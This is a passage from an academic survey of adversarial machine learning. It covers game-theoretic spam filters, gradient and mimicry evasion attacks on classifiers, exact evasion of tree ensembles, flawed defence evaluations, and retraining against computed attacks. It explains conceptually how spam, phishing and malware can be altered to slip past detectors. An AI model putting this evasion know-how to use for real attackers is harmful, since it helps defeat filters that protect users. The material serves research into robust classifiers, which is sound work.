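minimise over w and all τᵢ: Σ cᵢ · loss_B(s(xᵢ) + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²
subject to the equation for τᵢ for every message i

Each message now needs one extra number instead of a whole altered vector. The problem is still not convex, so standard software may find only a local optimum.

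In the simplest example, the sender's loss is the score itself, so the slope is 1 everywhere. With equal cost factors (d = 1/n), every message has τ = −1/ρ, and its score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ. For the toy filter, ‖w‖² = 4 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 6.25 = 14.75, so the drop is 14.75/ρ. The message with "free" and "offer" scores 3.5, so it escapes if ρ is below about 4.2. At ρ = 5, the sender reduces "free" from 1 to 0.6 and "offer" to 0.7, and raises "meeting" to 0.3 and "thesis" to 0.5. The new score is 0.55, so the filter still catches the message.

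A sender with this linear loss doesn't stop once the message passes the threshold. At ρ = 1 it lowers the toy message's score to −11.25, far below what delivery requires, while a sender with the logistic loss lowers it only to about −0.87. The logistic-loss sender also gives up sooner as the penalty on editing rises, and gets the message through only if ρ is below about 2.1.

Committing first changes which weights are best for the builder. Doubling every weight in the toy filter doubles the message's original score to 7 but quadruples the drop caused by the attack. At ρ = 5, the linear sender would then bring the score down to −4.8 and get through. Cutting every weight by 40% lowers the original score to 2.1 but raises the score after the attack from 0.55 to 1.04. The builder in the Stackelberg game accounts for how the weights affect the altered messages, whereas in a Nash equilibrium the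 builder treats those messages as given.

With the linear loss for the attacker and the hinge loss for the builder, the model is equivalent to an existing method, the support vector machine with uneven margins. The attack lowers every score by the same amount, κ = ‖w‖²/ρ. To have no loss, spam then needs an original score of at least 1 + κ, while legitimate mail needs one of at most κ − 1. A builder who could lower the threshold by κ after training would therefore undo the whole attack.

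The reduction to one level requires every feature vector to be reachable, meaning that some real email has exactly those features. Otherwise the point x + τw may not correspond to a real email, and the sender's best response can jump when the weights change slightly. The assumption is false when each feature records only whether a word is present, because the feature for "free" can be 0 or 1 but not 0.6. Brückner and Scheffer ran their experiments in a smaller space of weighted combinations of words, computed from the training mail by principal component analysis. Features in that space can vary continuously, but a finite vocabulary of present or absent words still produces only finitely many points in it.

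### Tests on later email

Brückner and Scheffer tested the Stackelberg filters on the four email collections in the table above, each with 75,000 to 170,000 messages. They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages for training from the 4,000 oldest in each collection, and repeated this 20 times. They divided each collection's remaining mail by date into 20 batches and compared the filters' F-measures on each batch. The table below shows on how many of the 80 batches the Stackelberg filter with logistic loss was significantly better or worse than each rival.

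| Rival | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| support vector machine | 69 | 6 |
| logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Stackelberg game with worst-case loss | 48 | 9 |
| Teo and colleagues' worst-case filter with feature scaling | 30 | 18 |
| Stackelberg game with linear loss | 23 | 10 |
| Nash logistic regression | 16 | 14 |

The 48 to 9 result supports the case against minimax, since the two filters differ mainly in what they assume the sender wants. But the result against Teo and colleagues' filter was much closer, and both worst-case filters usually beat the ordinary support vector machine. On this evidence, worst-case training is better than ignoring the attacker, and modeling the attacker's own interests is often even better. The near tie with the Nash filter shows that the order of moves made little difference.

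The experiment measured how well each filter kept working as mail changed over time. The collections date from various years between 1999 and 2010. Their spammers were responding to the filters that providers used at the time, not to the ones being tested, and the mail also changed for reasons unrelated to filtering. On TREC 2007, which covers only three months, the filters performed about equally well.

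The training sets were also small. As Brückner and Scheffer trained on more of the provider's mail, up to 3,200 messages, the advantage over ordinary filters shrank and the extra computing time grew. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on 490,000 messages, and little of the advantage would probably remain at that scale.

### Restricting the attacker again

Later work has tried to avoid assuming that feature vectors are reachable and that the sender's best reply is unique. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) replaces the edited messages with a sender who chooses a probability distribution and draws new messages from it. The word features can stay close to yes-or-no values while the distribution's parameters vary smoothly. Several distributions may be equally good for the sender, so the builder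 has to prepare for the one that is worst for the classifier. The paper reports more accurate predictions on later spam and fake reviews than with the 2011 model.

However, their model does not penalize the sender for straying from the original message. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a phishing email. They represented it as a vector using BERT, a language model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Rewording the email got it past a simple filter and left the sender with a loss of 0.869. Replacing it with random letters lowered the loss to 0.443, so the sender in the model would prefer gibberish that nobody could act on.

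Their remedy is to require a minimum cosine similarity, where cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors. The reworded email has a similarity of 0.992 to the original and the gibberish has 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 allows only the rewording. This is again an attack budget, but it limits changes in meaning, which suits text better than a limit on straight-line distance.

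Benfield and colleagues trained on the 2,000 oldest messages in a spam collection and tested on later years, up to 2006. The 2011 model beat ordinary logistic regression in many of those years, but the new model beat the 2011 model in every year but the last. On Amazon reviews, the 2011 model struggled to match ordinary logistic regression. These comparisons favor the new model because they use its best settings for each test year, which a builder could not know in advance. The results are clearer when training is repeated at fixed settings from 100 random starting points. Performance varied much less with the limit than without it, and the loosest limit tested gave the worst typical performance.

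Other researchers have kept the assumption that every vector is reachable and worked on finding the best solution instead of a local one. This is possible if both players use squared losses. The sender has a target score z for each message and minimises (s(x′) − z)² + γ‖x′ − x‖², where γ is the price of editing. The best reply gives the message a score of

(s(x) + αz) / (1 + α), with α = ‖w‖²/γ

which is a weighted average of the original score and the target. If the target for the toy message is −1 and γ = 14.75, then α = 1 and the score falls from 3.5 to 1.25. A change of variables turns the builder's problem into fitting a least-squares model whose solution must lie on a sphere, and algorithms can find the best point on a sphere even though the problem isn't convex.

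Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, give a fast method for this. On artificial data with 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, almost all of them zero, it took 0.7 seconds, while an earlier method that also finds the best solution took 342. With 90,000 examples, an existing iterative solver was faster than theirs. They also tested the method on real data about wine quality, building prices and insurance. Squared losses suit such predictions better than spam filtering, because a spammer with a squared loss and a target score of −1 would rewrite a message that scores −5 to make it look more suspicious.

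### When the attacker moves first

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, reversed the order of play. Their attacker first commits to a way of transforming all malicious inputs, and the builder retrains after seeing the result. Liu and Chawla also modelled the attacker as the leader. Such an attacker looks further ahead than the spammer in Dalvi et al., choosing a disguise that will still be worth using after the filter has adapted.

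One example is a detector that flags any computer sending more than a certain number of emails a day. A spammer can evade it by sending fewer, but then earns less. The detector's builder can lower the limit, but if it is too low, the detector will flag ordinary users. The two may settle at a volume and a limit that neither wants to change, and the builder can then judge whether the remaining error is acceptable.

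In their model, a malicious input that gets through earns max(k − a·|change|, 0), where k is its value unaltered and a is the penalty for each unit of change. They simulated a single feature that averages 5 for innocent inputs and 1 for malicious ones. With no attack, the best classifier misclassified only 0.22% of inputs. The attacker could multiply the feature's value in every malicious input by the same factor. With k = 1 and a = 0.2, tripling a value of 1 changes it by 2 and reduces the profit by 40%. When penalties were small, the attacker moved the malicious inputs so close to the innocent ones that even a retrained classifier missed many of them. As the penalty rose from 0 to 0.7, the attacker's best change shrank towards zero and the error rate returned almost to its original level.

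Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues use these calculations to choose features. A feature that separates the classes well today is a poor choice if attackers can easily fake it, but the classifier's builder can sometimes make faking it harder. A lender, for instance, can ask applicants for proof that they own a home.

Brückner and Scheffer object that an attacker who reveals the disguise before the builder chooses a classifier contradicts the usual idea of an adversary. This order also leaves the builder with an ordinary training problem, because the altered data is already available. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues answer that some classifier is in place before the game starts, and that the game describes the retuning that follows. The realistic order depends on how quickly each side can adapt. If a provider retrains within hours and a spammer needs weeks to design a campaign, the spammer is in effect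 the leader. The maker of a malware scanner that is installed on millions of computers and rarely updated is closer to being the leader.

### Choosing between classifiers at random

In the four-word game no pair of fixed choices is stable, but a stable pair exists if the players may randomise. Among the emails with both "free" and "offer" in the earlier example of 100,000, the builder flags every message except those that also contain both "meeting" and "thesis", which the filter lets through 5% of the time. A spammer who needs to add one word then expects 20 × 5% − 1 = 0, which is no better than sending the message undisguised and having it blocked. A spammer who needs to add two words expects a loss. In equilibrium, spammers add the missing word to only 8 of the 870 spam messages that are one word short. Together with the 13 spam messages that contained all four words anyway, these match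 the 21 legitimate messages with all four words, so the builder gains nothing by flagging such messages more or less often.

Such an equilibrium is hard to find because there are 2^(2ⁿ) classifiers to mix. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio showed that the builder can ignore nearly all of them and randomise only over thresholds on the attacker's reward, so that the filter flags an input more often the more the attacker would earn from it. Roussillon and Loiseau extended this approach in 2021 to a builder who knows only a probability distribution over the attacker's possible objectives.

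Vorobeychik and Li studied a builder who has just two trained classifiers and switches between them at random. Suppose they disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and the builder uses the first with probability p. An attacker who finds an input that evades the first classifier always succeeds when it is in use, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ when the other one is. The overall success rate is

1 − (1 − p)Δ

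and for an attack on the second classifier it is 1 − pΔ. The attacker aims at whichever classifier is in use more often, so the builder should use each half the time, even if one is much more accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

The improvement is small for good classifiers, because two accurate filters rarely disagree. If Δ is 10%, the attack still succeeds 95% of the time. Taken literally, the formula implies that two bad filters that disagree often are better, which Vorobeychik and Li call clearly unreasonable in practice. The attacker in the model also evades only one classifier at a time. An attacker who finds an input that evades both succeeds every time, however the builder randomises.

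They found that against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs instead of one carefully chosen input, the builder should usually just use the more accurate classifier. Bulk spam is closer to this case, while an email written to deceive one person is closer to a targeted attack.

### When the builder does not know the attacker's costs

Most of these equilibria assume common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the other's costs and knows that the other knows them. Adversarial risk analysis, which Naveiro and colleagues applied to spam, drops this assumption. The builder writes down a probability distribution over what the spammer might want and believe, draws many possible spammers from it, and works out each one's best edit. The results give the probability that a spam message x arrives as x′, which the builder uses in place of the single predicted disguise in Dalvi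 and colleagues' filter.

In the four-word example, suppose the builder thinks a delivered message is equally likely to be worth 20 or 1.5 to the spammer. At 1.5, it is worth adding one word but not two. The builder then expects about 5,960 of the 11,917 plain sales pitches to arrive unchanged, compared with 364 legitimate messages of the same form. The builder also expects about 6,840 spam messages with all four words, compared with 21 legitimate ones. The filter therefore flags both forms. Dalvi and colleagues' filter, built for a single known gain, let the plain pitch through. A pitch with exactly one of the two innocent words would still get through, because neither kind of spammer would send it, but the builder could prevent this by allowing for gains below 1.

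The method does not require an equilibrium or any assumption about what the spammer knows about the builder. Instead, the builder has to supply the distribution, with little data to base it on, as the attempt to estimate ρ showed. Simulating many spammers for every incoming message is also slow.

### People who change their own features

The same mathematics applies to people who are not attackers. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues consider an institution that publishes a rule and applicants who change their features to satisfy it whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. If a school admitted children partly by the number of books in their homes, parents could buy books that nobody reads. The institution moves first, as in the 2011 spam game, and can allow for the response by setting a higher bar. Honest applicants who would have met the original bar may then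 have to incur costs to meet the new one. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for finding a nearly optimal rule for one family of cost functions and shows that the problem is NP-hard for general costs. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats Stackelberg games of this kind as a special case of performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they predict. The leader's choice corresponds to the model's weights, and the follower's best reply corresponds to the data distribution those weights produce.

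## Measuring a classifier by attacking it (from 2013)

Game models produce new classifiers, but many builders already have one and want to know how well it would withstand an attack. Biggio, Corona and colleagues argued in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013) that the limits on real attackers were too complex for the existing game models. They instead used the attack model to test classifiers trained in the usual way, attacking each one with larger and larger budgets and counting the malicious inputs it missed.

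### Two early scores for linear filters

Researchers had already proposed two ways to score the security of a linear classifier. In 2009, Biggio and two co-authors introduced hardness of evasion, the minimum number of features an attacker has to change to evade detection, averaged over all malicious inputs. The toy message with "free" and "offer" counts as 2 because no single change lowers its score from 3.5 to the threshold.

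Weight evenness is quicker to compute because it doesn't require an attack. It assumes that an attacker has to change more features when no small group of them dominates the score. If Sₖ is the k largest weights' share of the total size of all d weights, then

E = 2/(d − 1) · [d − (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_d)]

E is 1 if all the weights are the same size and 0 if only one weight is nonzero. For the toy filter, the shares are 0.33, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so E is 0.84.

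In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016) trained 200 linear spam filters on different samples of email and found a correlation of nearly zero between the two scores. They suggest this is because weight evenness does not take the data into account. It does not account for the threshold either. Raising the toy filter's threshold from 0 to 2 leaves its evenness at 0.84, but adding "thesis" is now enough to get the message through.

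### Following the score downhill

Biggio and colleagues' attack applies to any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its features. The attacker solves

minimise s(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

where d measures the distance between the original and altered vectors and d_max is the attack budget. This attacker keeps lowering the score after the label has changed, because the builder could catch a message that only just passes by moving the threshold slightly. An attacker who has only an estimate of the score also needs some margin for error.

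The attack uses the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes. It takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, moves back to the edge of the permitted region if the step left it, and repeats until the score stops falling. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights. For a neural network or a support vector machine with a curved boundary, the gradient varies from point to point, and the attack can get stuck where the gradient is close to zero but the classifier still flags the input.

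To make this less likely, Biggio and colleagues added a term that draws the altered input towards known innocent examples x₁, …, xₙ:

minimise s(x′) − (λ/n) Σ k((x′ − xᵢ)/h)

The function k is largest when x′ is close to xᵢ, h controls how quickly k decreases with distance, and λ sets the strength of the pull. They called this the mimicry term. It makes the route less direct, so the attacker may have to make more changes.

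They first tried the attack on a linear support vector machine that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The budget allowed a change equivalent to turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Without mimicry, the altered 3 fooled the classifier but looked little like a 7. With mimicry, it became a visible blend of the two digits, and the classifier's score for it fell more slowly.

The main experiment was on malicious PDF files. Each feature counted how many times a file contained a keyword marking a particular type of embedded object. Removing an object can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. (In the running example, the spammer could add "thesis" but not delete "free".) The researchers used 500 malicious and 500 innocent files, half of them for training, and set every classifier to flag 0.5% of innocent files. They altered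 the keyword counts directly and considered it straightforward to build a PDF with the new counts.

Adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file past the linear support vector machine. Support vector machines with a curved boundary were harder to evade, and neural networks seemed much more robust than either. But adding the mimicry term made the attack far more successful against the same neural networks. Their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the plain attack had no slope to follow for many files. Against the linear classifier, mimicry made the attack less successful because it took a less direct route.

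The researchers also tested an attacker who knew the features and the type of classifier but not its weights or training data. This attacker labelled 100 files by querying the target, trained a copy on them, and attacked the copy. Without mimicry, the altered files evaded the target only slightly less often than when the attacker knew everything. This is further evidence that secrecy is a weak defence. However, the 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training data, and a real attacker might have only less similar files.

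### Detection at every budget

A security evaluation curve shows how the share of malicious inputs a classifier catches changes as the attack budget grows. Comparisons use the same false positive rate for every classifier. An ordinary test measures only the point on the curve where the budget is zero.

If the attack always finds the lowest-cost evasion, the curve's height at budget k is the share of malicious inputs whose minimum evasion cost is greater than k. When costs are whole numbers, the heights at budgets 0, 1, 2 and so on add up to the average minimum evasion cost, which is the hardness of evasion. Very different curves can have the same total. Suppose filter A misses 4 of 100 spam messages as written, and each of the other 96 needs three changes to get through. Filter B misses 10 as written, 54 need two changes, and 36 need five. The average is 2.88 changes for both filters.

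| Changes allowed | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 90 |
| 1 | 96 | 90 |
| 2 | 96 | 36 |
| 3 | 0 | 36 |
| 4 | 0 | 36 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both filters have a hardness of evasion of 2.88, but A is better against spammers who can make up to two changes, and B is better against those who can make three or four. Neither the ordinary detection rate nor this average shows the difference.

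Zhang and colleagues trained linear spam filters on words chosen either for accuracy alone or for both accuracy and hardness of evasion. Without an attack, the two kinds of filter had no statistically significant difference in the share of spam they caught. Once the spammer could change words, up to a limit of 20, the second kind was always significantly better.

Curves for real classifiers can also cross. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested neural networks on tabular data, which consists of records with fixed columns, such as loan applications. Without an attack, networks called TabTransformer and STG classified 69.5% and 66.4% of the loan data correctly. Under attack, their accuracies fell to 7.9% and 53.6%.

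The ranking of two training methods also reversed as the attack budget grew. On phishing addresses, at a distance of 0.5, a network called TabNet did better when it trained only on attacked examples than when it also trained on synthetic data. At a distance of 5, the version without synthetic data fell to 0%, while the best version with it stayed above 40%.

### The exact minimum for tree ensembles

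Gradient attacks don't work on decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a feature is below 3, and the results lead to a leaf that holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees and compares the total with a threshold. The total changes only in jumps, when a feature crosses one of the values used in the tests, so there is no slope to follow.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, took advantage of these flat steps to compute the exact minimum evasion cost. The questions divide each feature's range into intervals, and only the interval matters to the classifier. If the attacker wants to move a feature into another interval, the cheapest value is the nearest edge of that interval. The attacker therefore has a finite number of options, which a mixed-integer linear program can represent. (This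 is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.)

The program has a 0-or-1 variable for every question and another variable for every leaf. Its constraints require that

- the answers are consistent, so that a feature below 3 is also below 5;
- each tree uses exactly one leaf, and that leaf matches the answers;
- the leaf values add up to a total on the other side of the threshold.

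The solver then minimises the manipulation cost. The attacker's costs can differ between features, and the builder can add rules about valid inputs, such as requiring exactly one of several categories to apply.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input gets a positive total is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle with m conditions into an ensemble of m trees, each of which contributes 1 if its condition holds and −m if it doesn't. The total is positive only if every condition holds, so finding an input with a positive total solves the puzzle. The solver nevertheless took an acceptable time on the ordinary tree ensembles they trained.

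They compared seven classifiers that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 test images that all seven classified correctly. They measured the change needed to evade each classifier in four ways: the number of changed pixels, the total change, the straight-line distance and the largest single change. By every measure, the two tree ensembles were the easiest to evade, although their test errors (0.20% and 0.25%) were lower than the linear classifiers' (1.5%). Of the two linear classifiers, the one trained to favour a few large weights was clearly easier to evade, as one would expect from Dekel and colleagues' argument for capping weights.

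A support vector machine with a curved boundary appeared hardest to evade, but the evidence for this is weaker. The solver couldn't handle that classifier or the neural network, so the researchers attacked both with gradient descent and similar searches. The resulting costs are only upper bounds, because a better attack might have found lower ones. The comparison between the trees and the linear classifiers is sound because the costs for both are exact.

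The ranking also depends on how the test measures the attacker's changes to an image. Training the boosted trees on attacks limited by the number of changed pixels made them the hardest classifier to evade by that measure, but easier to evade than the original trees by the other three.

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) uses the same kind of program as its strongest attack. If this attack fails because the program has no solution, the failure proves that no evasion exists.

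### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

Most attacks don't search every possibility. If such an attack gets a message through with five changes, evasion takes at most five. If it fails, five changes or even one might still be enough. The neural networks in the PDF experiment seemed robust only because the attack was poor, and later researchers made the same mistake of relying on weak attacks when they tested defences for image classifiers.

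In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. The designers had argued that all nine defences would resist an attacker who knew everything about the classifier. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which give an attacker no useful direction. Some of these defences contained a step with no usable derivative, some made random choices, and some ran such long calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

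Each of these problems had a fairly simple solution. Some defences first cleaned up the image with a step that had no derivative but left the image almost unchanged. The attacker applied that step when computing the score and treated it as doing nothing when computing the gradient. For random defences, the attacker averaged the gradient over many random choices. For long calculations, the attacker rewrote the problem in terms of different variables. These attacks fully defeated six of the seven defences, reducing their accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh, reducing its accuracy to 55%.

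Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an attack is working badly:

- A single large step succeeds more often than many small ones.
- An attack that doesn't use the gradient beats one that does.
- An unlimited budget doesn't lead to 100% success.
- Random guessing finds evasions that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list of signs doesn't cover every case of obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues had already acknowledged that it might not.

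By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although almost all had been tested this way. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence and hadn't adapted it to their own. In other cases, the attack minimised a quantity that didn't correspond to success, so it could have failed even if it found the minimum.

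Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. This is a problem for standard benchmarks, which run the same attacks on every classifier. A benchmark can show that a classifier is weak, but a high score may only mean that the standard attacks are poorly suited to that classifier.

### Recent tests on tabular data and malware

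The columns of a loan application can't vary independently the way pixels can. A 36-month loan of $10,000 at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14, and a lender's software can reject a record with any other figure. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 considered which features an attacker can change, 38 enforced valid ranges and formats, and only 13 did both and also covered relationships between features.

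In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed how much the handling of these rules matters. They attacked neural networks that predicted loan defaults and online payment fraud, using the same budget each time. The table gives the average number of altered records that changed the network's prediction and obeyed all the rules.

| Attack | Loans | Online payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rules, then discard invalid records | 3.7 | 0.0 |
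| Repair the record after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Repair it and change only features the attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

The networks were the same in every row, so the counts in the first row are low because the attack spent much of its search on invalid records. On the payment data, restricting the attacker to features it controls removed most of the successes, because the network relied heavily on features that a fraudster can't change.

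On the loan data, the same restriction increased the number of successes, which couldn't happen if the attacks were perfect, because every record open to the restricted attacker was also open to the unrestricted one. The figure of 2,071.0 therefore understates what the unrestricted attacker could achieve, and 2,832.3 may be too low as well.

Discarding invalid records can also reverse a ranking of classifiers. Zeng and colleagues compared three kinds of classifier on the payment data, using an attack that doesn't need gradients. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. The neural network ranked first when they counted invalid records and last when they discarded them. With those records discarded, it scored 0.432 under attack and 0.433 without one, so the second ranking mostly reflects ordinary performance.

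TabularBench builds the rules into its attacks and counts an invalid record as a failed attack. It combines a gradient attack with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and selects candidate records. Simonetto and colleagues describe all their malware classifiers as completely robust, even those with no special training. But the malware data set has 24,222 features, most of them involved in every rule, and they call it challenging to attack. The result may reflect the limits of the attack more than the robustness of the classifiers.

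Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, present AURORA, a tool that runs five kinds of attack and gives less weight to unrealistic records. It reports an average over all the attacks and a worst case based on the most effective attack for each goal. The worst case is more relevant to security because an attacker can choose the best method. AURORA also combines several measures into a single robustness score, which makes results easier to compare but can't show whether the ranking of two classifiers changes as the attacker's budget grows.

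Tests of malware detectors increasingly include attacks on real programs. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors with separate tracks for feature-space attacks, attacks on real apps, and changes in malware over time. In the real-app track, detectors could flag at most 1% of benign apps as malware. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) still uses only feature-space attacks, partly because they are easier to control.

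Comparisons between detectors also depend on which malware the researchers attack. If each detector is tested only on samples it catches before they are altered, a weak detector may be tested on only the most obvious malware and appear robust. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) avoids this by attacking only samples that every detector catches at the same false positive rate, much as Kantchelian and colleagues did with their 100 images. But the detector that catches the least malware largely determines this common set, so the set leaves out less obvious samples that only better detectors catch. The study therefore also reports how much unaltered malware each detector catches.

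## Training on computed attacks (from 2014)

An attack computed to test a classifier can also serve as a training example. Globerson and Roweis had already trained classifiers against attacks, as had Brückner and Scheffer, but their methods needed a formula for the attacker's best change, which exists only for simple classifiers and certain kinds of feature. From 2014, researchers trained against whatever attacks a program could find. This let them handle features that record only whether a word is present, attackers who will make only limited changes, and eventually neural networks.

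### Adversarial risk

Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, represent the attacker by a function O(w, x). Given the classifier's weights w and a malicious input x, it returns the version of x that the attacker would send. The builder then minimises the adversarial risk:

L(w) = Σ loss(s(xᵢ), −1) over innocent inputs + Σ loss(s(O(w, xᵢ)), +1) over malicious inputs + δ‖w‖

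The last term is the usual penalty on large weights. The objective is only an estimate, computed on the training data, of the loss on future inputs. Each malicious training example represents a separate attacker whose ideal input is that example, so the training spam must be undisguised, as in Dalvi and colleagues' game.

Li and Vorobeychik work with two attackers. One is Lowd and Meek's spammer with a cost limit, B, who finds the lowest-cost change that gets the message through and gives up if its cost exceeds B. The toy message with "free" and "offer" needs two changed words. If each has a cost of 1, the spammer changes them when B is 2 and sends the original when B is 1.

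The other attacker weighs a lower score against the cost of reaching it, and minimises

min(0, s(x′)) + c(x, x′)

This attacker gains nothing from lowering a score that stays above the threshold. That makes the problem awkward to solve, so Li and Vorobeychik replace min(0, s(x′)) with s(x′) and restore the original message if the result is still flagged. This method can choose an evasion that isn't worth its cost, although they state that it yields either the best evasion or, where none is worth its cost, the original. If each change to the toy message costs 1.6, the simplified attacker adds "thesis" and drops "free", because each lowers the score by more than 1.6. The score falls to −1, which is worth 1 to the attacker, but the changes cost 3.2, so sending the original at no cost would have been better. The simplification can therefore make the attacker change messages too often, and a classifier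 trained against it somewhat too cautious.

### Solving for the weights and the attacks together

Because O depends on the weights, this is a bilevel problem like the 2011 Stackelberg game. Brückner and Scheffer had to let features such as "free" take fractional values such as 0.6 to reduce the attacker's part to one equation. Li and Vorobeychik kept yes-or-no features and wrote the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program for linear classifiers with the hinge loss and an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values).

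The program works from a list of candidate attacks. A variable zₐᵢ is 1 if attacker i uses candidate a and 0 if not, and each attacker uses exactly one. Another variable, r_b, is 1 if the classifier lets candidate b through. For the spammer with a spending limit, the main constraint is

Σ zₐᵢ · cost(a, i) ≤ cost(b, i) + M(1 − r_b), for every candidate b

where the sum runs over the candidates a. If b gets through, the attacker's choice cannot cost more than b. If b doesn't get through, the very large number M makes the constraint hold automatically. (The chosen candidate must itself get through, a condition that the printed constraints leave out.) If the choice exceeds the spending limit, the program uses the original message instead.

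The full program would need an attacker for every spam message and a candidate for every possible feature vector. With 30 words, there are over a billion possible vectors. Li and Vorobeychik reduced the number of attackers by sorting the spam into 100 clusters and using each cluster's average message to represent the rest. In their tests, 80 to 100 clusters gave an error rate close to the best they could reach.

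Constraint generation reduces the number of candidate attacks the program must consider. The program starts with a few random candidates and finds the best weights against them. An extended version of Lowd and Meek's algorithm then computes an attack on these weights for each cluster, and the program adds the new attacks to its list and solves again. It stops when no new attacks appear. The final weights may not be the best possible, since the attack algorithm can miss the attacker's best evasion. Even with clustering and constraint generation, the method handles only dozens of features.

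### Swapping a word for an equivalent

Most cost functions charge a spammer for every word that differs from the original. Replacing "free" with "gratis" then counts as two changes, although the sales pitch is the same. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, the 2014 paper in which they first presented the integer program, call such a swap feature cross-substitution. They group the features into classes of equivalents and set the cost at

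c(x, x′) = Σᵢ min over j of aᵢ|x′ⱼ − xᵢ|

where j ranges over the features in i's class that the attacker has changed. If the spammer drops "free" and adds "gratis", the new value of "gratis" matches the old value of "free" and the reverse, so the swap costs nothing. Adding "gratis" without dropping "free" still costs the usual amount.

The toy filter has no weight for "gratis" or "deal". A spammer who replaces "free" with "gratis" and "offer" with "deal" lowers the score from 3.5 to 0, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged.

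Sparse classifiers, which give most features a weight of zero, are especially vulnerable to synonym swaps. Once the filter has a weight for a common word such as "free", a rarer synonym adds little accuracy on ordinary mail, so feature selection tends to discard it. A spammer who replaces "free" with that synonym then removes the full weight of "free" from the message's spam score. If the filter had kept both words, the swap would lower the score only by the difference between their weights.

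Li and Vorobeychik measured the effect on Enron email, Ling-Spam and a collection of internet advertisements. They ranked features by how much their frequency differed between the classes, trained four kinds of classifier on the top few or the top several hundred, and attacked each one. On the Enron mail, classifiers usually needed more features to reach their lowest error under attack than without one. Swapping words for equivalents raised the error further, and larger groups of equivalents raised it more. Words were grouped by spelling, with up to two letters differing in the smallest groups and up to four in the largest. Even the two-letter limit, which covers disguises such as "vi@gra", treats "offer" and "other" as equivalent, so the experiment probably overstates what a spammer could do while keeping the message readable.

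A simple remedy is to represent each feature class by a single feature that is present if any member of the class is. This often beat Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filters on the Enron mail but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. The integer program had a clearly lower error than the Stackelberg filters and an ordinary support vector machine on all three collections. However, the test used the attacker that the program was trained against, which gave it an advantage over the Stackelberg filters, since they prepare for a different attacker. As the attacker's query budget grew, the program spread its weight over more features, even though an L1 penalty favours weights of zero.

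In the same year, Wang, Liu and Chawla (2014), in *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*, took the opposite view, that L1 penalties are the best defence against attackers who change only a few features. Most of the evidence from other work is against this view, including Dekel and colleagues' argument for capping weights and Kantchelian and colleagues' comparison of two linear classifiers.

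### Retraining until no new attack appears

A method limited to dozens of features is of little use for a spam filter with thousands. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, proposed a much simpler procedure that works with any learning method and any program that computes attacks:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Compute an attack on that classifier for each malicious training example.
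3. Add every attacked input that is not yet in the data, labelled as malicious.
4. Retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2 until an attack produces nothing new.

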